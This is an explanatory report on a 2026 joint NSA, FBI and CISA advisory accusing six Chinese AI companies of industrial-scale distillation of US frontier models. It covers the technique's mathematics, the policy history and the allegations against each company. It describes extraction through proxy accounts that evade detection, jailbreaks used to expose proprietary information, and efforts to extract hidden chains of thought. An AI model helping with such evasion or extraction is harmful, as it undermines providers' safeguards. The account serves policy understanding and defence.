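# The September 2026 NSA, FBI and CISA advisory on Chinese distillation of US AI models

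## What is the advisory, and what is distillation?

On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies published a joint cybersecurity advisory, AA26-251A, whose title begins *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks; the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps public bodies and companies defend their computer systems. They accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of training AI models on the answers of American models, without permission and on an industrial scale.

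All six companies develop large language models, programs that generate text or computer code in response to a written request, called a prompt. The American models in question are Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Grok from xAI. Training one model on the outputs of another is called knowledge distillation, and many AI developers do some of it. But the agencies' central allegation is that distillation of US models is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI, and that it has gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web noted in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the agencies claim Beijing likely knew about the distillation, not that it ordered it. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, rejected the allegations, and none of the six companies answered requests for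 comment.

### What kind of document it is

A cybersecurity advisory is a technical warning. CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* defines it as detailed information on a threat, including the attackers' methods and the traces they leave, with recommended steps for detection and defence. "Joint" means that several agencies sign it. In the advisory's number, 26 is the year and 251 is the day of the year. Likewise, an advisory on the Medusa ransomware in CISA's list is numbered AA25-071A and dated 12 March 2025.

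An advisory creates no legal duty. CISA can issue binding directives, which it describes in *Cybersecurity Directives*, but they apply only to certain federal civilian agencies. OpenAI or Anthropic can ignore every recommendation in AA26-251A without breaking a rule. The document contains accusations against the companies it names but does not penalise them. A fine, sanction or trade restriction would need a separate decision under another legal power.

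NSA's announcement, which Intelligence Community News reprinted in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, is addressed to cybersecurity analysts and "other network defenders in the AI ecosystem", in practice a small readership. In *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, WaterISAC (2026) passed the advisory on to the American water utilities it serves, but noted that the defensive measures are meant for AI developers and fall outside a utility's usual concerns. The agencies marked the document TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it.

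The advisory opens with an executive summary, which makes the general accusation and gives US AI companies three immediate recommendations: detect suspicious use, quietly alter the answers that suspected distillers get, and share intelligence with one another. The attribution section then goes through the accused companies one by one and lists the US models that each allegedly used. *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (SecureWorld, 2026) describes the rest of the advisory. The agencies sort the companies' alleged techniques by the categories of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems and the matching defences. They add four practices that the catalogue lacks, then set out the countermeasures at length.

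These agencies routinely issue advisories, but distillation is an unusual subject for them. Two weeks before this one, NSA (2026) had joined the FBI in a more typical warning, about a China-linked hacking group that targets military and critical infrastructure. Such hackers enter systems without authorization, whereas a distiller sends questions to a model and keeps the answers, as a paying customer also does. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary published two months before the advisory, Sokhansanj (2026) stresses that distillation doesn't involve breaking into a developer's internal systems or downloading the model itself.

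### Models, tokens and the API

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They process text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers bill by the token.

A model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text generated so far. The software running the model then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Generating a 500-token reply therefore produces 500 full sets of probabilities, but the customer normally sees only the tokens that were picked.

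Customers use a model inside their own software through an API, or application programming interface. Their program sends a prompt to the provider's servers and receives a text answer. Each prompt and its answer make up one exchange. The model's parameters never leave the provider. The agencies allege that billions of tokens were extracted over millions of exchanges. That would average roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, or a page or two of text, but the agencies' figures are too vague for a reliable estimate.

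### Distillation with the teacher's full probabilities

The term "distillation" comes from three Google researchers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer what a large and slow model had learned to a small one that was cheap enough to serve many users. People now call the first model the teacher and the second the student. (Rich Caruana and collaborators had earlier compressed a whole group of models into one by a related method.)

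They started from the idea that a model's wrong answers are informative. An image classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot. The teacher's full list of probabilities includes this difference, which the label "BMW" on a training photograph leaves out, and it gives the student a good deal of information about how the teacher generalises to new cases.

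The difficulty is that these probabilities can be minute. A confident classifier of handwritten digits may give a particular 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and numbers that close to zero have almost no influence on training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by softening the distribution. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each candidate $i$, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

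$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution and lifts the small probabilities.

Training then reduces a number, the loss, that measures how far the student's predictions are from a target. Hinton and colleagues used a weighted average of two losses, which one can write as

$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

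$p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, with the temperature in the superscript; $y$ is the correct answer, with 1 for the right candidate and 0 for all others. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest for a given target when $q$ matches it, so the first term rewards agreement with the teacher and the second rewards being right. The first term's effect on the student's parameters shrinks as $1/T^2$ when the temperature rises, and the factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance. The best results generally came with considerably less weight on the second term. At a temperature of 1, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out, the two terms merge and the student trains on a blend of the correct answer and the teacher's probabilities.

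An invented example with a three-word vocabulary shows what the first term adds. The prompt is "She poured the tea into the", and the correct next word is "cup". Two student models give "cup" the same probability but differ on the other two words.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 (rounded) | Student A, T = 1 | Student B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
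| mug | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Both students have a loss of $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$ against the correct word alone, so this loss does not distinguish student A, which gives more of the remaining probability to the mug, from student B, which gives more to the piano. Against the teacher's probabilities at $T=1$, student A has a loss of 0.59 and student B has a loss of 0.68. At $T=2$, with the correction factor of 4, the losses are 3.57 and 3.90. The gap grows from 0.09 to 0.33, so training moves student B away from the piano more strongly.

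Distillation had a large effect in the original experiments. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images, while a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the teacher's softened probabilities, at a temperature of 20, reduced its errors to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one setting to correct the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's estimates of how much other digits resembled one. In speech recognition, one student kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten separate models. These were small classifiers by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much a modern language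 model gains from a teacher.

### Distillation through an API

A company that buys access to Claude or GPT cannot follow this recipe as written, because the formula needs $p$ and an API answer is ordinarily just text. The word has widened accordingly. Sokhansanj describes how "distillation" used to mean training on the teacher's probability distribution and now also covers prompting a frontier model, collecting the prompts with their answers and training on the pairs. As of July 2026 he saw no evidence that the distillers were getting token-level probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*, likewise describes attackers who have only the teacher's outputs to work with. (The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, so it speaks for the alleged victims.)

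The training step in this version is supervised fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. If $x$ is the prompt and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the student's loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This is the second term of the earlier formula, applied at each position in the text, with the teacher's token in place of the correct one.

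In the tea example the API returns "cup", and the student trains on the target 1, 0, 0, which omits the probabilities the teacher gave to "mug" and "piano". Repeated requests can recover them. If the provider samples from the unsoftened probabilities, the teacher will answer "mug" about nine times in a hundred, and over very many exchanges the average loss on sampled words equals the loss on the full distribution at $T=1$. But this is much less efficient than seeing the probability table, which would take hundreds of requests to estimate. The one-in-a-million distinctions that Hinton and colleagues found valuable would take millions of requests each. Repeating a request helps less with longer answers, because two samples soon diverge and no longer provide two draws at the same point in the same text. Hinton and colleagues noted in 2015 that soft targets carry much more information per training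 case than single labels do, so a student needs fewer cases. This is one reason to expect anyone distilling through an API to want a great many exchanges.

The distiller also cannot see the teacher's internal activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, which a developer can use when distilling its own model. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before the final answer, but providers often hide or summarise it. A student may therefore have to train on final answers without the steps that led to them, which helps to explain why the agencies list extracting this reasoning among the more advanced tactics.

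Training on text has advantages too. An answer of several hundred tokens supplies several hundred training targets, compared with one for a labeled photograph. Text also works between any two models, whereas matching probabilities token by token is awkward when the teacher and student divide text into different tokens.

Sokhansanj includes using a frontier model as a judge or verifier in the modern meaning of distillation, even though this copies none of the model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for good results. A frontier model can judge which results are good, and the student then trains on those judgments of its attempts. By distillation, the agencies may therefore mean anything from copying worked solutions to having Claude grade a student model's attempts, and these could differ a lot in what they contribute to the finished model.

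### Where the agencies draw the line

Most distillation is uncontroversial. The largest models are expensive to run, and the UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) lists reasons for wanting a smaller one: large models use a lot of energy, need several specialised processors at once, and can take several seconds to respond, which is too slow for some real-time applications. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The Frontier Model Forum considers this authorised, along with distilling openly released models whose licence permits it, and mentions models that run on a phone or specialise in a field such as the life sciences. Sokhansanj quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who called legitimate distillation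 a "vital part" of creating open models.

The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" but object to what they describe as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale". The training step is the same in both cases, so the difference has to lie in the circumstances. The agencies cite alleged violations of the US providers' terms of use, the use of proxies and third-party services to hide where requests come from, the volume of the activity, and the targeting of what they call restricted proprietary capabilities. In its announcement, which Manufacturing Business Technology reprinted as *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, CISA instead emphasizes purpose. It calls distillation a "valid training method" that becomes misuse when a company uses it to get a competitor's capabilities faster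 and more cheaply than by legitimate development.

Most press accounts treated conduct as what makes distillation abusive. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarised the alleged abuse as coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts, use of proxy infrastructure and bypassing of providers' controls. SecureWorld similarly read the advisory as an argument against a pattern of behaviour, not for restricting distillation itself.

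The choice of test matters because American companies also distil their rivals' models. Sokhansanj recounts that at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". CyberScoop reports in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that companies and open-source groups commonly distil other AI systems for legitimate work. xAI's Grok is one of the four model families that the agencies present as victims. If using a competitor's outputs to save time and money were enough to make distillation malicious, xAI's conduct might well qualify. Volume and concealment distinguish the cases better, but volume is a matter of degree, and the summary of the advisory sets no number of exchanges above which distillation is no longer ordinary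 practice.

The terms used for this kind of distillation reflect the dispute over it. The agencies call it "malicious", the Frontier Model Forum calls it "adversarial" and Anthropic calls it "illicit". A more neutral term is "unauthorised distillation", meaning distillation that breaks the terms of use set by the teacher model's provider. This term leaves open whether the distiller hid its identity, how much model output it collected and whether it broke any law.

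## Why did the agencies publish it in September 2026?

The agencies allege that the campaigns began in late 2024, almost two years before the advisory. Distillation was at first one American company's complaint about a Chinese rival, but by the time of the advisory the president had given the NSA orders about it.

### From a company's complaint to a White House memo

The early suspicions were about DeepSeek. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, reports that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, saw users linked to DeepSeek on OpenAI's API in 2024. DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and its low reported costs startled the industry. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, White House "AI czar" David Sacks told Fox News in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model with knowledge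 distilled from OpenAI's models.

This was still mostly a dispute between two companies. A provider that catches a customer breaking its terms of use can close the accounts or go to court, and Sacks's remark on television did not commit the government to any action. OpenAI took the matter to Congress in February 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that the company wrote to members of the House select committee on China, which deals with strategic competition rather than breaches of contract, about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil its models and those of other US labs. Anthropic and Google also reported distillation of their models that month.

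OpenAI had a strategic case against distillation. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, partly because of the American advantage in computing power. US export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. If distillation lets those developers use less computing power, it erodes the advantage that Washington wants the controls to protect.

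The White House adopted the complaint in April. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios's office sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memo, NSTM-4, on the "adversarial distillation" of American AI models on 23 April. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US frontier models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, to expose proprietary information.

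Kratsios wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a passage quoted by Asia Times. He warned that foreign companies could still release products that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* also reports his claims that distillers can strip out the guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", and that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models as detection improves. His account is slightly at odds with the agencies' later claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development and threatens US technological leadership, although both could be true if the distilled models are good enough for most buyers.

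In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) reports Kratsios's promise that the administration would share information about distillation with US AI companies, help them coordinate, work out best practices for detecting and countering it, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. Only the last of these would directly affect Chinese companies, and Kratsios promised only to explore it. Uren thought the plan reasonable but weak, and compared it to the measures that had failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He considered restricting chip exports the government's most effective tool, but the memo left it out.

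The memo named no company. Kratsios referred only to "these foreign entities" in a post on X about it, and the White House didn't reply when Security Management asked for more details about the threat. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the accusation against a particular model or developer.

### The State Department's cable

Names came a day later. Satter (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a cable dated 24 April in which the State Department told US diplomatic and consular posts around the world to raise distillation with their host governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February. (The Next Web later recalled the White House raising the issue in April and "naming three of these companies", but that description fits the cable and not the memo.)

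The department wrote that it wanted to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". So it was addressing foreign users as well as the companies doing the distilling. It repeated Kratsios's argument that distilled models look comparable on selected benchmarks without matching the original, a point relevant to prospective customers. On the day of the cable, DeepSeek launched a preview of a new model adapted for chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The department also sent separate instructions to Beijing for a démarche, a formal diplomatic complaint, to the Chinese government. China's embassy in Washington had already called the White House's accusations "baseless allegations".

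### Trump's order to the NSA

The NSA ordinarily writes technical warnings for network defenders, unlike Kratsios's science office and the State Department. President Trump gave the NSA a task on distillation on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum deals with how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy, test and use AI. It uses the word "distillation" only once and never uses the word "China", although Government Executive (2026) described it as focusing heavily on protecting American models from foreign adversaries.

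In section 4(c), Trump gave the NSA director, the secretaries of war and energy and the director of national intelligence 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships were meant to help secure the most advanced US AI technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The NSA was to act through its AI Security Center. Trump suggested sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, helping companies vet their staff, and doing security research that the companies could not do alone.

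The 120 days ran out on 3 October, and the agencies published their advisory on day 95. SecureWorld reports that the advisory cites both NSPM-11 and NSTM-4. The deadline is a good reason to expect the NSA to produce something by early autumn, but it doesn't explain why the agencies made their accusation public. Trump asked for partnerships with companies, which the NSA could have pursued in private, and section 4(c) mentions neither the FBI nor CISA.

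### The dispute over Kimi K3

The subject became much more urgent on 16 July, six weeks after Trump's order, when Moonshot AI released a new Chinese model, Kimi K3. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, Gordon (2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. According to Quartz (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said that only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. Moonshot also promised to publish the parameters on 27 July, which would make K3 an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. A US provider could not then undo the effects of any distillation by closing accounts.

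Shares in Moonshot's Chinese competitors fell sharply. The day after the release, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared the reaction to the one DeepSeek had caused. *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (DW, 2026) said China had gone from as much as five years behind the United States in top-tier AI to a few months behind. As with R1, American officials had to work out how a company with restricted access to the best chips had got so close.

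On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that if overseas models were "stealing from our great companies, we have the ability to sanction them". The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that let it quickly switch access methods when it risked detection. His wording leaves unclear whether the government gathered this information itself or got it from Anthropic.

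Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If Moonshot did have access to some of the best chips available, part of K3's quality may come from computing power. The model's strength alone would then be weaker evidence that Moonshot copied Fable.

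Kratsios made the accusation on 22 July, although CyberScoop places it in June. *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* (Park, 2026) gives the July date, and SiliconANGLE's report of 23 July says he posted "on Wednesday", which was the 22nd. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) also places the accusation in July. June is too early because Moonshot had not yet released K3.

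China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a spokesperson said the American accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal backing. The spokesperson pointed to the very short interval between the release of US frontier models and Chinese ones, and said that some Chinese models already lead the world. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It threatened "all measures necessary" in response to any action that did China substantial harm.

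The Georgetown translators noted that the ministry flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled US models while arguing that distillation is common in both countries. These positions are compatible, but the second would matter much less if the ministry expected everyone to accept its denial. Its point about timing has some merit, since a short interval limits how much output a rival can collect from a new model. But that doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on another model's answers.

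### What the agencies added in September

By September, the White House had already made the general accusation and accused Moonshot of copying Fable. The advisory was more detailed than earlier US accusations, according to the Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies in the State Department's cable, although Anthropic had already publicly accused Alibaba. They listed the American models that each company allegedly used, including twelve for DeepSeek and eighteen for Moonshot, and gave rough dates. Outsiders can check such specific lists, for instance against the models' release dates, which they could not do with Kratsios's memo. The agencies also described the alleged techniques in far more detail than Kratsios had.

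The agencies assessed that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, which went further than the passages of NSTM-4 quoted in news reports. In those passages, Kratsios placed the distillers "principally" in China but did not tie them to its government. SecureWorld points out that the agencies' assessment is an inference, not a documented finding.

SecureWorld interprets NSTM-4 as setting US policy on distillation and the advisory as its technical companion. The advisory's contents support this interpretation. In April Kratsios had promised companies information about the distillers' tactics, help with coordination and a set of best practices. The advisory partly fulfils all three promises by describing techniques and recommending defences. His promise to explore ways of holding the distillers accountable was still outstanding.

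A public list of companies and alleged conduct, signed by the NSA and the FBI, would be useful to anyone who later wanted to justify sanctions. The Next Web went further, arguing that the change of form was significant because a technical advisory with model-by-model attribution is what appears "shortly before sanctions are discussed". But officials and legislators had already been discussing sanctions for months. Bessent had raised them in July, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that a House committee advanced a bill authorising them the day before Kratsios issued his memo.

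Chinese academics have offered a less flattering explanation for the escalation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the April memo, calls distillation a pretext for a new round of technology controls and attributes the controls to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models. The timing gives this view some support, because US officials' accusations were loudest just after a Chinese release had impressed the market. But a strong new model would also prompt an honest investigation into how its developer had built it.

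### The Trump–Xi talks

The agencies published the advisory in early September, with talks between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping planned for later that month. Chan reported that AI governance was likely to be on the agenda. The timing was similar in April, when Kratsios issued NSTM-4 three weeks before a Trump–Xi summit planned for 14 May, as The Next Web noted at the time. Axios wrote that the April accusation could complicate Trump's trip, and Satter expected the memo and cable to raise tensions that a truce the previous October had eased.

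An early September date is about what one would expect even with no summit in view. The agencies had little room to publish much earlier, because they accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5 data to train K3 and must have completed at least that part of the text after the model became public knowledge in mid-July, less than eight weeks before publication. Trump's deadline of 3 October limited how long the NSA could comfortably wait. Making two accusations shortly before two meetings could also be a negotiating tactic, in which Washington puts a grievance on record to use in negotiations later. But the two leaders were meeting often in 2026, and almost any date between April and September fell within a couple of months of a summit.

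Diplomacy may have influenced what the government did more than when it did it. Uren suspected that Kratsios had left chip restrictions out of the April memo because a quarrel over chips could upset the May meeting. An advisory would fit the same caution in September, since it let Washington accuse six companies by name without imposing a penalty that Beijing would have to respond to. Bessent, who had threatened sanctions in July, told an audience in Dallas on the day of publication that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

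## What is each of the six companies accused of?

The NSA, CISA and FBI devote most of their company-by-company account to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and give the other four a few sentences each. The table below summarises the allegations against all six.

Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes (Opus is large, Sonnet medium and Haiku small), and the number after the name gives the generation. OpenAI's Codex models specialise in programming. "Agentic" abilities are those a model needs to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

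| Company | Alleged period | US models | Abilities sought | Chinese models said to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano", GPT-5; previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, agentic functions, question answering, creative and professional writing | R1, V3 |
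| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and "4.5 Thinking", Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 Codex, gpt-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, "Nano Banana"; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o), Kimi K3 (from Fable 5) |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, image and character creation, combining training methods | Qwen family |
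| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; "Gemini 1", Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and 4.1; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini | Coding, agentic functions | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | Its AI models in general |

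Several entries under "abilities" are training methods. When the agencies write that Moonshot distilled "SFT optimization", they presumably mean that it collected answers to use in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), since Claude doesn't do fine-tuning for customers. For reinforcement learning, they may mean that a US model graded the student model's attempts or wrote tasks for it to practise on, but the wording is too vague to tell which.

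### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. V3 is its general-purpose model. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and DeepSeek made it by training the base version of V3 further. The agencies allege that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce synthetic training data, meaning text that one model writes for use in training another. They say that it targeted particular fields of knowledge in order to save on computing power and research. (CyberScoop gives the two models as R1 and "R3", but the agencies wrote V3.)

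DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the American models it allegedly used to train them existed.

| US model on DeepSeek's list | Public release | Out before R1? | Out by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear | Yes |
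| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025 if GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

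Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to contribute to V3 or R1 as DeepSeek first released them. OpenAI has never sold a model called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", so these entries probably refer loosely to GPT-4o mini or the small versions of GPT-4.1. None of the listed Claude, Gemini or Grok models could have contributed to those first releases. Developers sometimes let the public try a new model under a code name before launch, but usually only for days or weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out eight months after R1.

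DeepSeek kept using the V3 and R1 names, releasing an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. The agencies probably used "V3" to mean something close to the whole line of models up to V4, which appeared in April 2026. In that case, V3.2 could have drawn on all twelve American models, because the newest of them, Sonnet 4.5, came out two months before it.

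Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period in which DeepSeek allegedly distilled them, so the dates conflict whichever version of V3 benefited. If the agencies wrote "mid-2025" but meant "late 2025", that would resolve the conflict, but they would have got a central date wrong. The correction would not explain the claim about R1. DeepSeek last updated R1 on 28 May 2025, six days after Anthropic released Sonnet 4, so the five newest models on the list could have added little or nothing to any version of R1. The agencies link the whole list to "R1 and V3" jointly and never say which data went into which.

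The charitable reading also fits badly with the agencies' description. They identify R1 as the model "released in early 2025". They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but that figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which DeepSeek finished in 2024. Data collected later in 2025 can't be a missing cost of that model. The agencies' argument about cost works only if the data came from GPT-4, GPT-4o or some American model that they don't list.

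The agencies say that DeepSeek was after reasoning capabilities, but their list contains no model from OpenAI's o1 series. The obvious candidate would be o1, the first widely available reasoning model, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024, four months before R1. However, OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, which would have made it less useful for distillation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o can reason step by step when prompted, but OpenAI had not trained them to produce the long, self-correcting reasoning for which R1 became known. The allegation is therefore much easier to believe of DeepSeek's later models than of R1, the January 2025 release that made the company famous.

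Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek was still distilling well after mid-2025. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes operations that the company disrupted. WDEZ reports that DeepSeek was among seven Chinese labs Anthropic accused of distillation. The agencies name no DeepSeek student model later than V3, although V4 was on sale by the summer of 2026. They say the campaign has run "since at least late 2024", which could include later activity, but the only detail they give about it is the badly dated list.

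### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up founded in 2023. Its models and chatbot are both called Kimi. According to Gordon, it raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. One of the accused companies therefore part-owns another, although the agencies describe their campaigns separately. Moonshot also has American customers. Cursor, which makes programming software, used Kimi to help build its coding agent. Thinking Machines, an American AI lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. In that case an American company distilled a Chinese model, though Moonshot had released K2.5 as an open-weight model for others to build on.

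The agencies claim that Moonshot took data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the alleged purpose was to improve supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the late stages of training.

The timeline makes the claim about K2 possible. Moonshot released K2 on 11 July 2025, fourteen months after GPT-4o came out. The agencies date the campaign to "at least mid-2025". That would have been late to start collecting data for K2, but "at least" allows for an earlier start.

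The timing is tighter for K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 24 June that the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on Fable 5 about two weeks earlier, and that Anthropic had responded by shutting off access for everyone. Fable 5 was evidently back on the market by mid-July, when Gordon compared its price with K3's. But anyone collecting its answers had only a short, interrupted period to do so, and proxies would not have helped while the model was off.

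This timing makes the allegation harder to support, but it is still possible. A model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes a long time to train on general text, and Moonshot must have done nearly all of that training before it could have obtained much from Fable 5. It could have added Fable 5's answers during fine-tuning, which needs far less data and can be done in the last weeks before a release. Caixin's summary is consistent with this. If so, Fable 5 would have influenced how K3 uses its knowledge more than the knowledge it gained from basic training, and the phrase "to train its Kimi-K3 model" could suggest a larger role than the dates allow.

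Moonshot's list of eighteen American models has other oddities:

- "Nano Banana" is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the agencies list separately, so they may have counted one model twice. "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is also not a separate model. It is Sonnet 4.5 with its extended reasoning switched on.
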